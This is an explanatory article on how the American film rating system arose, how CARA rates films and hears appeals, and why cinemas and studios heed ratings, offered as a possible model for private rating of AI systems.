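# Film ratings as a model for assessing AI systems: private bodies that rate but cannot block

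## What is a rating body that cannot block, and why did American film get one?

The American film rating system is a private scheme for telling parents what is in a film before their children see it. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade association of the large American film studios, launched it in 1968 together with the cinemas' trade body and an association of film importers. A division of the MPA, the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), watches the films that producers submit and puts each in one of five categories, from G for general audiences to NC-17 for adults only. No law requires a producer to submit a film, and CARA has no legal power to stop anyone from showing one. It had rated nearly 30,000 films by its fiftieth year, according to the MPAA's *"G" Is for Golden* (2018), the association's own history of the system. (The MPA called itself the MPAA until 2019.)

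A private body could in principle rate artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the same way, without waiting for a legislature. Whether that would work depends partly on why the film industry agreed to ratings and what the ratings replaced.

### Ratings, certificates and licences

A rating is a published judgement that places a product in a category and leaves the decision to release it to others. In 2018, CARA rated *Avengers: Infinity War* PG-13, citing violence, language and crude references. The rating gave parents information about the film and was not a test that the film could fail.

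A certification is an assessor's statement that a product or company meets a stated standard, so it has a pass mark. Hollywood had certification long before it had ratings. From 1934, the studios' association gave a certificate of approval, usually called the seal, to films that obeyed its Production Code, a set of rules about what films could show.

A licence is legal permission that a firm needs before it can release a product or operate a business. Maryland's film law, which the Supreme Court described in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), made it unlawful to sell, lease, lend or exhibit a film in the state until the State Board of Censors had approved and licensed it.

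Of these, only the licence needs the power of the state, but the others can still do harm. The political scientist Douglas Dow writes in Middle Tennessee State University's *First Amendment Encyclopedia* (2009) that many cinema chains will not show an unrated film and many publications will not carry advertisements for one. A producer who skips the rating breaks no law but may lose much of the audience. That loss comes from business decisions by cinemas and newspapers, and another cinema can decide differently. "Cannot block" therefore means that the body has no legal power to block a film. A private body may still come close to blocking in practice if its members also own the outlets that reach the public, as was the case for the Production Code's administrators for years.

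### Censor boards and the Production Code

Chicago set up the first local film censorship board in 1907, run by the police. Pennsylvania created the first state board in 1911, but its funding was late, so Ohio's board began reviewing films first. By 1926, seven states and more than 100 cities had created boards. The boards agreed on little. Pennsylvania's objected even to references to pregnancy, arguing that children in the audience believed in the stork, and New York's cut a scene of a chimpanzee having its diaper changed.

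Ohio's law created a full licensing system. A distributor paid a fee and showed the film to the board, which could approve only films that it judged "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character". Anyone who exhibited a film without approval faced a penalty. The distributor Mutual Film challenged the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). The justices held that showing films was "a business pure and simple", closer to the circus than to the press. They also rejected the complaint that words like "moral" and "harmless" gave the censors no real standard, because they thought common experience made such terms precise enough. The free-speech part of the ruling concerned only Ohio's constitution, since Mutual Film had dropped its federal claim on appeal, but in practice the ruling left the boards secure for decades.

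The studios cut different versions of their films for different boards and tried to guess what the boards would object to. In *Motion Picture Ratings in the United States*, an account from his time as CARA's chairman, Richard Mosk writes that the industry published a list of scenes censors had ordered removed, to guide filmmakers. In 1922 the studio heads chose William Hays, an official from President Harding's administration, to lead a new association, the forerunner of the MPA. Hays issued a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls", which grew into the Production Code in 1930. The Code had little force until 1934, when the association opened an office to enforce it and began to require a certificate before release, with a $25,000 fine for violations.

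The fine was probably the smaller part of the Code's power, because the association's member studios also exhibited many of the country's films. For several decades, Mosk writes, no major studio's picture played in an American cinema without the seal. Joseph Breen, the Code's chief enforcer, could therefore go beyond what any censor board had told him to do. He used a rule against offending foreign countries to stop several anti-Nazi films before the Second World War, including an adaptation of the novel *It Can't Happen Here*.

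The Code lost its power because the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that the major companies could no longer control the theatres in their distribution systems. Billheimer's *The Rise of the Rating System* explains that independent and foreign films without a seal could then get first-run screenings. Some films that broke the rules were popular with the public. *Some Like It Hot* (1959), with its cross-dressing, gambling and innuendo, was among the biggest hits of its year and drew six Oscar nominations. The association still had its standard and its certificate, but a film could now do well without meeting the standard or getting the certificate.

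### The courts weaken the licence

Government controls were weakening over the same years. In November 1950 New York's education department licensed *The Miracle*, an Italian film. It ran for about eight weeks in New York City while hundreds of letters and telegrams arrived for and against it. The state's Board of Regents then watched the film, decided that it was "sacrilegious" and had the licence withdrawn. The distributor sued. The Supreme Court held in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952) that the First Amendment protects films as it does books and newspapers, and stopped following *Mutual Film* where it said otherwise. The justices ruled that a state could not ban a film for sacrilege, but left open whether it could censor obscene films under a clearly drawn law. States could therefore still license films, but on fewer grounds.

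*Freedman* dealt with procedure. A Baltimore exhibitor showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to the Maryland board. The state admitted that the film would have received a licence, and convicted him all the same. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because of how the system treated anyone whom the board refused: the ban took effect at once, the exhibitor had to go to court to lift it, and in the one reported case that gave a timetable, final vindication had taken six months. From then on a board had to meet three conditions:

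- The censor carries the burden of proving that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period the censor must either license the film or go to court, and any restraint before the court rules can only preserve the status quo.
- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

Two justices, Douglas and Black, would have abolished film censorship. The majority did not go that far, but it required the state to do much more work than before to refuse a film. It also noted that Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, and that only four states and a few cities still had active censorship laws.

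In 1965, film licensing looked like a dying practice, and the studios had little apparent reason for urgency. But on 22 April 1968, the Supreme Court decided two cases that pointed to a different kind of control, based on the age of the audience.

*Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) concerned magazines, not films. A shop owner on Long Island had sold magazines with nude pictures to a 16-year-old boy. Adults could lawfully buy the same magazines, but New York made it a crime to sell them to anyone under 17. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It held that a state may set a stricter rule for minors because parents are entitled to the support of laws that help them bring up their children, and because the state has its own interest in children's welfare.

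The other case came from Dallas. Under a 1965 ordinance, a board of nine unpaid members classified films as suitable or not suitable for people under 16. A cinema needed a special licence to show a "not suitable" film, had to advertise the classification, and faced a fine of up to $200 if it knowingly let in a child without a guardian or spouse. The board classified the French film *Viva Maria* as "not suitable" without giving reasons. Eight members voted for this, though only five had watched the film. The trial judge agreed that "two or three features" looked unsuitable, but declined to make findings because he was too busy.

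The Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1968) struck the ordinance down, but only because its standards were too vague. Terms such as "sexual promiscuity" could mean almost anything, and a filmmaker who cannot tell what is restricted may "choose nothing but the innocuous". The justices did not object to age classification itself and, citing *Ginsberg*, repeated that a state may keep from juveniles material that it could not keep from adults. They also noted that other localities were already using the Dallas ordinance as a model. Those localities could now try again with more precise wording.

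### What each side wanted in 1968

Jack Valenti, a former aide to President Johnson, became head of the MPA in 1966 and disliked the Code from the start. In his first year he negotiated over whether *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* could use the word "screw" (the compromise was "hump the hostess"), and a studio released *Blowup* without approval. In an essay that the MPAA later put on its website, Valenti said he acted because of changing social currents, directors determined to make the films they wanted, and the possible intrusion of government. He recalled more than 100 hours of meetings over five months with groups including the cinema owners and the importers.

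The last of those reasons seems to have mattered most when Valenti had to persuade others. James Wall (2000), in *To protect children*, describes a 1968 planning session that he attended as a church representative. Valenti told the film executives there that they needed a voluntary system of their own or would end up under legal controls from state and local governments. Wall was writing three decades later and had supported the plan, so he may have remembered events as simpler than they were. But his account fits what Valenti said publicly in 1969, when he told a newspaper association that the alternative to ratings was "censorship and/or classification by law". An article in The Christian Century adds that the Dallas ruling strengthened Valenti's case with studio heads and cinema owners. That is plausible, although the article wrongly says that Dallas had banned the film for everyone.

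The studios feared a return to the patchwork of the 1910s, with a different age rule in every city. They also wanted to make franker films, partly because television was taking their audience, and a film that carried a warning for parents could be franker than one that had to suit everybody. The cinemas faced a more immediate threat, because the Dallas ordinance fined exhibitors and Maryland had prosecuted an exhibitor in *Freedman*. The founders' accounts contain less about the importers, but both *Burstyn* and the Dallas case concerned foreign films. According to Wall, the churches supported the plan because it promised to keep adult material away from children.

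Valenti (2001), in *The film industry's voluntary movie rating system and why it has endured*, told a Senate committee that the system began on 1 November 1968. *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America* lists its backers as the nine major studios, the National Association of Theatre Owners (now Cinema United) and the International Film Importers and Distributors of America. The original four categories, from which the present five developed, were G, M for mature audiences, R for restricted, and X, which barred children altogether.

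| Category | Who may see the film in a cinema | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G | All ages | 1968 |
| PG | All ages, with parental guidance suggested | 1968 as M; later GP, then PG |
| PG-13 | All ages, with a strong caution to parents of children under 13 | 1984 |
| R | Under-17s only with a parent or adult guardian | 1968 |
| NC-17 | No one aged 17 or under | 1990, replacing X |

The M rating confused parents, who could not tell whether it let children in. According to Washingtonian's *How Movie Ratings Were Born in DC* (2018), M became GP in 1972, but according to MTSU's encyclopedia, it became PG in 1969. PG-13 followed complaints about a scene in the PG-rated *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* in which a priest tears out a man's beating heart. NC-17 replaced X after pornographers adopted the X.

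The censor boards had been losing in court since 1952, and the two that lasted longest outlived the launch of ratings by many years, so ratings may not deserve all the credit Mosk gives them for the boards' collapse. Maryland's board closed in 1981 under a state law for abolishing useless agencies. Dallas kept its classification board until 1993, even though distributors repeatedly got its "not suitable" grades overturned in court. Ratings probably made new age-classification laws less attractive to politicians, since parents already had some guidance, but nobody can say how many such laws would otherwise have passed and survived in court. Mosk points out that in most other countries, government bodies classify films and their decisions have the force of law.

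### Evaluation and licensing in AI

Evaluating an AI model means running it on chosen tasks under set conditions, scoring what it does, and inferring from the scores what it can do or tends to do. A tester might give a model a hundred programs with known security flaws and count how many it can exploit, or put it in a simulated office and watch whether it deceives its supervisor. The results could inform a rating, a certification or a licence, but an evaluation is not itself any of these. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use "approval regulation" to mean a regime in which the state requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a product may go forward. They draw on the US Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a new medicine off the market until it is satisfied with the trials. Governments can also require testing or disclosure without the power to block a product.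 A 2023 executive order required developers to report certain test results on powerful models to the federal government, but did not require them to get approval. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Senators and advocacy groups have proposed licences for advanced AI, but as of December 2026 no American law appears to require a licence to release an AI model.

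## How does a film get its rating, and how can the producer contest it?

CARA works under written rules that the MPA and the theatre owners' association set jointly. The current text, the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), took effect on 24 July 2020 and does not appear to have changed since. Revised rules on film advertising, the Motion Picture Association's *Advertising Administration Rules* (2025), took effect in August 2025.

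Suppose an independent company has produced a family drama for $20 million and wants a PG-13, but an angry father in the film uses the F-word twice.

### Submission and fee

The producer applies online, agrees to the rules and names a contact. CARA will discuss the rating only with the contact and anyone the contact authorises. CARA's *Film Submissions for Ratings* lists fees that rise with the film's cost, from $3,150 for a film that cost less than $500,000 to $27,000 for one that cost more than $75 million. The imaginary drama would cost $16,000 to rate. A small distributor pays less, as little as $2,600, if it had no part in making the film, took in under $5 million the year before and is handling a film that cost under $15 million.

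The fees cover the rating board's costs. Joan Graves, who chaired CARA in 2018, said in the MPAA's history that the fee scale lets "the little guys pay much less than the bigger guys". Low-budget films do pay less in dollars, but they pay far more as a share of their budget, about 3% for a $100,000 film compared with less than 0.03% for a $100 million one.

The producer can ask for advice before the film is finished. The chair may look at a script or a few scenes and say what rating they are likely to get, and CARA has a Filmmaker Liaison who gives guidance at any stage. According to CARA's *About Us*, Mario Moogan has held that post since August 2024. He is also a senior rater, so he could advise on a script and later help to rate the film. To keep advice separate from rating, the rules bar the raters and the appeals board from considering the chair's advance advice. Raters often give films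 with many computer effects a preliminary rating and point out scenes where the finished effects might lead to a higher rating. They settle the rating only after seeing the final cut.

### Who the raters are

Every member of the rating board must be a parent and may have no other tie to the entertainment industry. Raters must have a child aged 5 to 15 when they join. They can serve for up to seven years, but must leave sooner if all their children reach 21. The head of the MPA appoints the chair with the agreement of the president of the theatre owners' association, and the chair chooses the raters and promotes some of them to senior rater. The chair and senior raters may have children of any age and can stay much longer. Scott Young, a senior rater in 2018, was on the board for more than 30 years.

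The board had nine members in 2018, including a chiropractor and a former telephone-company service representative. Graves found raters through referrals and in places like parent-teacher meetings and hair salons. The members came from several states, but raters have to live in Los Angeles while they serve.

CARA publishes the names of its chair, now Kelly McMahon, and its senior raters. It keeps the other raters' names secret so that producers and campaigners cannot pressure them. Critics have long objected to this secrecy.

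### The vote

At least five raters must see a film, McMahon told CNBC in 2022, and CARA tries to use an odd number to avoid ties. At least one must be a senior rater. As soon as the film ends, each rater marks a ballot with the rating he or she thinks most parents would choose. The raters don't discuss the film before voting, so their initial votes are independent. The senior rater then announces the result and leads a discussion in which the raters explain their votes and how strongly they feel about them.

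Under the formal rules, the raters "reach agreement" on a rating. In practice a simple majority decides, according to CARA's *Resources & FAQS*, and the chair breaks any tie. Each rater then fills in a final ballot that gives a rating and describes the content that justifies it. CARA does not show these ballots to outsiders, including the producer, who normally hears the result within a day or two.

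The raters are supposed to set their own taste aside and judge what a majority of American parents would think suitable for their children. CARA commissions surveys of parents to inform these judgments. The latest, described in the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Film Ratings Maintain High Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (2026), covered 1,502 parents of children aged 5 to 16, and McMahon said that CARA uses the findings to improve its framework. In a 2018 survey for the association, 79% of parents were extremely or very concerned about their children seeing graphic sex scenes, compared with 60% for graphic violence and 56% for the F-word. Surveys like these measure what worries parents in general, so a handful of raters still have to guess how most parents would rate a particular film, which few parents have seen at that point.

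### What each category allows

The rules define each category in a paragraph or so, and until recently parents had little more detail. In November 2025 the Deseret News reported that the MPA had quietly put a much fuller guide online, CARA's *Ratings Guide*. Young, by then a ratings consultant, told The New York Times that the association had never given out so much information. The guide explains dozens of terms and describes what parents can expect at each level, but it does not replace the rules. The table combines the rules and the guide.

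| Category | Violence | Language | Sex and nudity | Drugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G | Minimal, usually comic and harmless | Everyday expressions | None | None |
| PG | Mild, usually without blood or visible wounds | Some profanity | Innuendo; brief nudity that is never sexual | No use, perhaps a mild reference |
| PG-13 | Sometimes realistic, sometimes extreme or persistent, but generally not both | Stronger words, normally with one F-word at most | Muted sexual activity; nudity that is generally not sexual | Usually infrequent marijuana use or misuse of prescription drugs |
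| R | Often graphic, with visible injuries | Harsh profanity, including sexual uses | Fairly realistic sex; sexual nudity | Hard drugs, sometimes in graphic detail |
| NC-17 | Exceptionally graphic or brutal | No separate test | Explicit sex; very detailed nudity | Extremely realistic and pervasive use |

Most of these tests are matters of degree, and the raters weigh each scene in the context of the whole film. A few are firmer, such as the rule that any drug use normally means at least a PG-13. No theme, however grim, can by itself raise the rating above PG-13, but the way the film depicts it can. For example, a film that heavily implies a suicide may still get a PG-13, while one that shows the act is likely to get an R.

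Nearly 58% of the films that CARA rated in its first 50 years received an R, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Famously secretive, MPAA pulls back the curtain on ratings* (2018). Another 18% received a PG, and less than 2% received either an NC-17 or its predecessor, X.

### Counting expletives

The father's two outbursts fall under the only test in the rules that depends on a count, which covers "the harsher sexually-derived words", such as the F-word. A film that uses one of these words once, as a curse, must get at least a PG-13. A film must get an R if it uses such words more than once, or even once in a sexual sense.

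The raters may still choose PG-13 if two-thirds of them, in a special vote, think that most parents would accept that rating because of the context or because the words are inconspicuous. On a panel of five, this exception needs four votes instead of the three needed for an ordinary rating.

McMahon told CNBC that exceptions usually go to films in which a character repeats the word within a short time or says it in an emotional scene. She thought a film with more than three uses probably could not stay at PG-13. This is consistent with the 2025 guide, which allows one use in a PG-13 film and, "although not the norm, possibly one or two more". She also said a sexual use always brings an R, although the written exception seems broad enough to cover sexual uses too.

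The imaginary producer has some hope because the father swears in an emotional scene, but the raters do not have to make an exception. *Philomena*, in which Judi Dench plays a woman searching for the son she had to give up for adoption, received an R for two F-words. Its distributor complained loudly, Dench made a video for a comedy site, and within days the distributor won a PG-13 on appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Weinstein Co. wins MPAA appeal to overturn R-rating for 'Philomena'* (2013).

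### Descriptor and certificate

Every rating except G comes with a descriptor, a short phrase giving the reasons for the rating. The chair or the senior rater settles the wording with the raters, using their ballots. Some descriptors are very specific, such as the "intense depiction of very bad weather" in *Twister* (1996). Others depend on distinctions few parents would guess. According to the guide, most "strong bloody" violence is both strong and bloody, while much "strong/bloody" violence is only one or the other.

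A descriptor lists only the content strong enough to warrant the film's rating. A film rated R for "sexual content" alone may therefore also contain plenty of fighting and swearing, if none of it goes beyond PG-13 level. A parent who reads the descriptor as a full list of the film's content won't expect them.

If the producer accepts the rating and descriptor, CARA issues a certificate, usually within 48 hours. From then on, every copy in American cinemas or on sale for home viewing must be identical to the version the raters saw. The producer must also send every trailer, poster and online advertisement to the MPA's advertising staff for approval, and can lose the rating for breaking the rules. Eight people reviewed more than 68,000 such items in the year to August 2018.

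An independent producer who dislikes the rating can decline it and release the film unrated. MPA members have agreed not to release unrated films in cinemas. Producers who want a different rating can edit the film or appeal.

### Cutting the film

Suppose the raters give the drama an R. The senior rater explains the decision to the producer's contact and says what would have to change for a PG-13. Here the producer only has to remove one of the two words and send the scene back. CARA charges nothing to review the change. It may look at several versions of a film before everyone is satisfied, and the chair can space out the screenings so that the raters do not become numb to the material.

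McMahon told CNBC that most dissatisfied producers choose to cut their films. Most films that first receive an NC-17 come back in a version that earns an R, as *Midsommar* (2019) and *The King's Man* (2021) did.

Changing a film becomes harder once CARA has issued the certificate. Before release, the producer must give up the old certificate and pay $2,700 for a new rating. After release, the original version keeps its rating, and CARA can only issue a separate one for the new version. If the two ratings differ, the distributor must take the original out of cinemas before showing the new version, and normally wait 90 days so that the public does not confuse the two.

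The producer chooses which rating to aim for and may keep every scene, so CARA is right, as far as its formal powers go, that it does not decide what films may contain. But CARA tells a producer who needs a PG-13 what to take out, and the public sees the edited version.

### The appeal

If the producer wants to keep both words, the only option left is to go to the appeals board. The fee is 10% of the rating fee, with a minimum of $250, so the producer in this example would pay $1,600. The producer must file within 25 business days of the certificate and at least 25 business days before the film opens. A producer who gets the certificate less than five weeks before opening is usually too late to appeal. The rules allow one appeal for each version of a film and two in total.

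People from the film business dominate the board, and critics have objected to this. The head of the MPA chairs it. Each member studio names three representatives, and up to eight cinema companies may name up to three each. Independent producers and distributors also have places, as do up to four outside organisations that know what parents think suitable for children. Only one person from any company may vote on a given film, and nobody whose company has an interest in the film may take part. The quorum is nine, including at least three members from the MPA's side and three from the theatre owners' side.

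The hearing follows a fixed order:

1. The board watches the film.
2. The producer's side speaks for up to 15 minutes, and CARA's chair or a deputy answers for up to 15.
3. Each side has 10 minutes to reply, and the members ask questions.
4. Both sides leave, and the members discuss the case and vote by secret ballot.

Neither side may mention how the rating would affect ticket sales or how other countries have classified the film. Both sides may compare the film with other rated films if they submit the titles in advance. However, the chair tells members to disregard a comparison if the members have not seen all of the other film, or if parents' values have changed since CARA rated it. Up to three outside organisations may send observers, who cannot speak or vote. In 2018, two observers represented religious groups and one came from the Geena Davis Institute on Gender in Media.

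A member may vote for the producer only if the rating was "clearly erroneous", meaning clearly inconsistent with the standards for that category. Thinking that PG-13 would have been a slightly better choice is not enough. The producer also needs two-thirds of the votes, which is six if nine members vote, so a five-to-four vote in the producer's favour would leave the R in place. In October 2022 the horror film *Infinity Pool* kept its NC-17 on a tied vote (CARA, 2022).

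The producer can ask only for the next less restrictive category, so a film rated NC-17 can move to R but not to PG-13. Only producers and distributors may appeal. A parent who thinks a PG-13 film should have been rated R can write to CARA but cannot appeal. Because nobody can ask for a stricter rating, the procedure can correct ratings that are too harsh but not ones that are too lenient.

A producer who loses may still cut the film and submit it again. Any further dispute about the rating goes to mediation and then to binding arbitration in Los Angeles, because the producer agreed to this when submitting the film.

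### How often producers appeal

CARA (2024) reported that it rates about 500 to 600 films a year and that producers usually appeal fewer than five of those ratings. In 2017 it rated 563 films. Producers appealed five of those ratings and overturned one. CARA's busiest year was 2003, when it rated 940 films, which the association attributed to the popularity of DVDs.

The round numbers in CARA's announcements can be too high. In April 2017, CARA (2017) still cited 800 to 900 films a year and "fewer than a dozen" appeals, well above the actual totals for that year. CNBC reported around 700 films for 2022.

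Appeals have become even rarer. CARA's list of announcements, which runs to March 2026, includes five appeal decisions since the start of 2020, the most recent on *The 4:30 Movie*.

| Film | Date of decision | Original rating | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Military Wives* | February 2020 | R | Upheld |
| *My Fake Boyfriend* | May 2022 | R | Upheld unanimously |
| *Infinity Pool* | October 2022 | NC-17 | Upheld on a tied vote |
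| *Asteroid City* | April 2023 | R | Changed to PG-13 |
| *The 4:30 Movie* | March 2024 | R | Upheld |

McMahon says appeals are rare because CARA now works so closely with filmmakers that they have less reason to appeal. That may be part of the reason, but cutting a film incurs no fee and can follow the senior rater's advice, whereas an appeal costs money, takes weeks and needs a two-thirds vote. A producer may therefore cut a film even if they think its rating is wrong, so the small number of appeals is weak evidence that producers agree with their ratings.

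*Asteroid City* was first rated R for "brief graphic nudity". Its director, Wes Anderson, argued the appeal with an executive from the distributor, Focus Features, and McMahon spoke for the rating board. Anderson won, and the film became PG-13 for "brief graphic nudity, smoking, and some suggestive material" (CARA, 2023). The new descriptor added the smoking and suggestive material because they were too mild to count towards an R but strong enough to count towards a PG-13. It still called the nudity graphic, so the board had apparently accepted that description but decided that the scene did not justify an R. Under the guide that CARA published two years later, "graphic" nudity normally means R or NC-17, with an exception for some artwork.

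Kevin Smith thought he was making a PG-13 film with *The 4:30 Movie*, but the raters gave it an R for sexual content because of sexual references in its dialogue, according to JoBlo's *Kevin Smith's The 4:30 Movie earns an R rating for sexual content*. Smith and a producer, Jordan Monsanto, contested the rating before the board, McMahon and the senior rater Matt O'Connor defended it, and the board upheld the R.

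*Kevin Smith Details Ratings Battle With MPA Over The 4:30 Movie* lists Smith's earlier successful appeals: *Clerks* and *Zack and Miri Make a Porno*, both from NC-17 to R, and *Jersey Girl*, from R to PG-13. By the same account, *Yoga Hosers* (2016) dropped from R to PG-13 simply because Smith publicly announced that he would appeal.

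## If no law requires a rating, why do film companies and cinemas heed it?

A film's rating matters mainly because of what other companies do with it. An independent producer who loses an appeal, as Kevin Smith did over *The 4:30 Movie*, can still turn down the rating and release the film without one. Most independents who want a cinema release get their films rated anyway. In its advice to them, CARA explains that most cinemas prefer to show rated films.

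### The studios' promise

Members of the Motion Picture Association (MPA) have agreed to show their films in American cinemas only with a rating. Under rules that the MPA issues jointly with the theatre owners' association, they must submit every film they produce or distribute for those cinemas. The duty also covers parent companies and majority-owned subsidiaries, so a studio can't avoid it by releasing a film through a smaller label it owns. Selling the film to an independent distributor doesn't remove the duty either, because the rules apply to any film a member produced.

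A few independent film companies have taken on the same duty. An independent company that wants seats on the appeals board must agree in writing to submit all its films and release them only with their ratings.

The studios' promise also makes it easier for cinemas to turn away unrated films, because they lose few popular titles if the largest suppliers send only rated ones.

### Cinemas that say no

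In 2011 and 2013 Cinemark, then the third-largest American cinema chain, had an official policy against showing any NC-17 film, while other chains had informal policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Blue is the Warmest Color’* (2013). Cinemark applied the ban even to an art-house cinema it owned near Northwestern University, so students there had to travel into Chicago to see *Shame*, a 2011 drama about a sex addict.

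In the Los Angeles Times' *Will an NC-17 rating help or hurt ‘Shame?’* (2011), John Fithian, then head of the theatre owners' association, called it a "myth" that his members would not play NC-17 films, though he admitted that one of the ten largest chains had a formal ban. Most chains had no fixed rule, but if even one large chain refuses a film, the distributor cannot show it in any town where that chain has the only cinema.

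If cinemas let anyone into unrated films, a distributor could escape an R by dropping the rating. CARA gave an R to *Bully* (2012), a documentary about bullying in schools, and the appeals board refused a PG-13. Its distributor, Harvey Weinstein, wanted teenagers to be able to see it without their parents. SlashFilm's *The Weinstein Company's 'Bully' Battle Heats Up* quotes a letter Fithian sent him during the dispute, warning that cinemas mostly treat unrated films as if they were NC-17. Dropping the rating would therefore have restricted the film's audience more than the R did.

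He released the film unrated anyway, and the association softened its position. It now advised cinemas to treat *Bully* as an R, because CARA had originally rated it R and the content had not changed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Bully’* (2012). The advice was not binding, and the four largest chains responded differently. As the film opened, two refused to show it, Regal treated it as an R and AMC relaxed its usual policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regal Cinemas, country’s largest theater chain, will play ‘Bully’* (2012). Within weeks Carmike, the fourth-largest, was booking it too, the Los Angeles Times (2012) reported, leaving Cinemark as the only one of the four not showing it.

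*Bully* had a sympathetic subject and a distributor good at attracting press coverage. The chains would probably have been less flexible about an unrated horror film. Even so, the case shows that cinemas' refusal to show unrated films was a commercial habit that some would drop for the right film.

### Shops, advertisers and contracts

Video shops could refuse films too. In January 1991, a few months after NC-17 replaced X, the video chain Blockbuster decided not to stock films with the new rating. Donald Wildmon, a minister who led the American Family Association, called off his campaign against the chain when he heard. He told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that his group was "going to put the stigma on NC-17 just like it was an X". Blockbuster had carried *The Cook, the Thief, His Wife and Her Lover* without a rating, under its own label for restricted viewing, before the film received an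 NC-17. CARA had created the NC-17 rating to separate serious adult films from pornography, but it also made those films easier for campaigners to target.

*Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2000), a report by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, describes similar limits on advertising. Half of the major television networks had policies restricting commercials for R-rated films, for instance to news and sports programmes or to the hours after 9 or 10 p.m. The rest judged each commercial separately. The big cinema chains generally showed a trailer only before films within one rating category of the film it advertised, so a trailer for an R-rated film could run before a PG-13 film but not a PG one.

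A financier or distributor can also write a maximum rating, such as R, into a contract, so that a director who delivers an NC-17 cut has broken the agreement. These contracts are usually private, so it is hard to say how common the clause is or how often it decides a dispute about a cut.

### CARA's own penalties

CARA can also punish companies that use its ratings and break its rules, for example by showing a version that the raters have not seen. The Motion Picture Association's rules list these sanctions:

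- CARA may revoke the film's rating.
- If the film has no rating yet, CARA may suspend work on it or drop it altogether.
- CARA may stop processing the distributor's other films, for as long as the heads of the MPA and the theatre owners' association think appropriate.
- The distributor may lose access to the rating system for up to 90 days.
- The two heads may impose any other sanction that they consider appropriate.

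Revocation is the harshest of these for a film already in release, because the distributor must immediately withdraw every rated copy from cinemas and ask home-video distributors to return theirs. The 90-day limit applies only to exclusion from the system, and the rules state no maximum for how long work on a distributor's other films can be halted.

For most violations, CARA's chair sends the facts to the head of the MPA, and a hearing follows within ten business days of the notice to the distributor. The head of the MPA and the president of the theatre owners' association hear evidence from both sides and make a final decision. They can drop the case if the distributor has since corrected the violation. Advertising violations have a separate procedure.

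These sanctions hurt only companies that need ratings. A 90-day exclusion could make a distributor miss a cinema date six weeks away, but it would barely affect one that sells only to film festivals. CARA's contracts with producers and its trademarks in the rating symbols give it some legal backing, but most of the penalty comes from cinemas that prefer not to show unrated films.

### What to do about an NC-17

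Suppose CARA gives an NC-17 to a film that cost $10 million. The rating fee was $8,500 and an appeal would cost another $850, so CARA's charges hardly affect what the producer does next. The producer's options depend on whether an MPA member produced the film or is distributing it.

| Choice | MPA member | Independent | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release it as an NC-17 film | Yes | Yes | No teenagers under 18; some cinemas, shops and media outlets refuse it |
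| Cut it to get an R | Yes | Yes | No further fee, but the public sees a different film |
| Appeal for an R | Yes | Yes | $850, several weeks, and a likely defeat |
| Refuse or surrender the rating and show it unrated in cinemas | No | Yes | Some cinemas refuse it, and others may treat it as NC-17 |
| Skip cinemas and release it unrated at home | Yes | Yes | No ticket sales |

Studios usually cut a film to avoid an NC-17 and very rarely release one with that rating. In July 2026, director Sébastien Vaniček said he had trimmed one scene of his horror film *Evil Dead Burn* to avoid an NC-17 (Bria, 2026, *Evil Dead Burn Required One Cut To Avoid An NC-17 Rating*). A director's cut of Ken Russell's *The Devils*, scheduled for October 2026, was to be Warner Bros.' first NC-17 release in more than 20 years (Zwiezen, 2026, *WB Is Releasing Its First NC-17 Movie In Over 20 Years*).

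CARA gave *Blue Valentine* (2010), a drama about a failing marriage, an NC-17 for "a scene of explicit sexual content". The scene implied oral sex and showed very little nudity. The rating was appealed, which is a less common response. The director, Derek Cianfrance, said he could not alter the scene without undermining the film.

The distributor, The Weinstein Company, had to accept the rating before it could appeal, and announced its acceptance in a press release. The Los Angeles Times' *'Blue Valentine' ratings war (of words) continues* (2010) treated the announcement mainly as a publicity exercise. The company hired well-known lawyers, invited Hollywood to a special screening and collected signatures online. It also brought the appeals board a dossier, which it said was 200 pages long, including letters from parents and psychologists. The company said about 80% of the audience at a test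 screening in Kansas City thought the film deserved an R, but it arranged the screening and reported the result itself, which makes the figure less reliable.

Harvey Weinstein and a lawyer, Alan Friedman, argued against *Blue Valentine*'s NC-17 rating in December 2010, and Joan Graves spoke for CARA. The hearing took about 40 minutes, according to TheWrap's *Harvey Wins! MPAA Overturns ‘Blue Valentine’s NC-17*. The 14-member board changed the rating to an R without any cuts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Blue Valentine’ wins an ‘R’ rating on appeal* (2010), distributors had brought six appeals that year. This was the third to succeed and the first to turn an NC-17 into an R.

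The company had said that if it lost, it would release the film uncut as an NC-17. As an independent, it could instead have surrendered the rating, as it did with *Bully* two years later, an option a studio would not have had. A distributor might find the campaign harder to repeat today, because the current rules forbid appeals meant to generate publicity and let only people who worked on the film's production or distribution before the rating argue the case.

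*Blue Valentine* took $9.7 million in North American cinemas, according to The Numbers' *All Time Domestic Box Office for NC-17 Movies*, which includes the film even though it was released with an R. *Shame*, another sexually frank drama with a well-known star, kept its NC-17 a year later and took $4.0 million. A comparison of two films can't show how much of that gap the rating caused.

### What a stricter rating costs

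NC-17 films earn very little as a group. The Numbers' *Box Office History for NC-17* lists 22 such films released from 1995 to 2025. *Showgirls* (1995) took $20.4 million, and no other film on the list reached $6 million. NC-17 films had 0.38% of the North American box office in 1995, almost all of it from *Showgirls*, and no more than 0.07% in any later year.

| Film | Year | North America | Rest of the world |
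| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Showgirls* | 1995 | $20.4 million | $17.4 million |
| *Bad Education* | 2004 | $5.2 million | $35.1 million |
| *Lust, Caution* | 2007 | $4.6 million | $60.6 million |
| *Shame* | 2011 | $4.0 million | $16.4 million |
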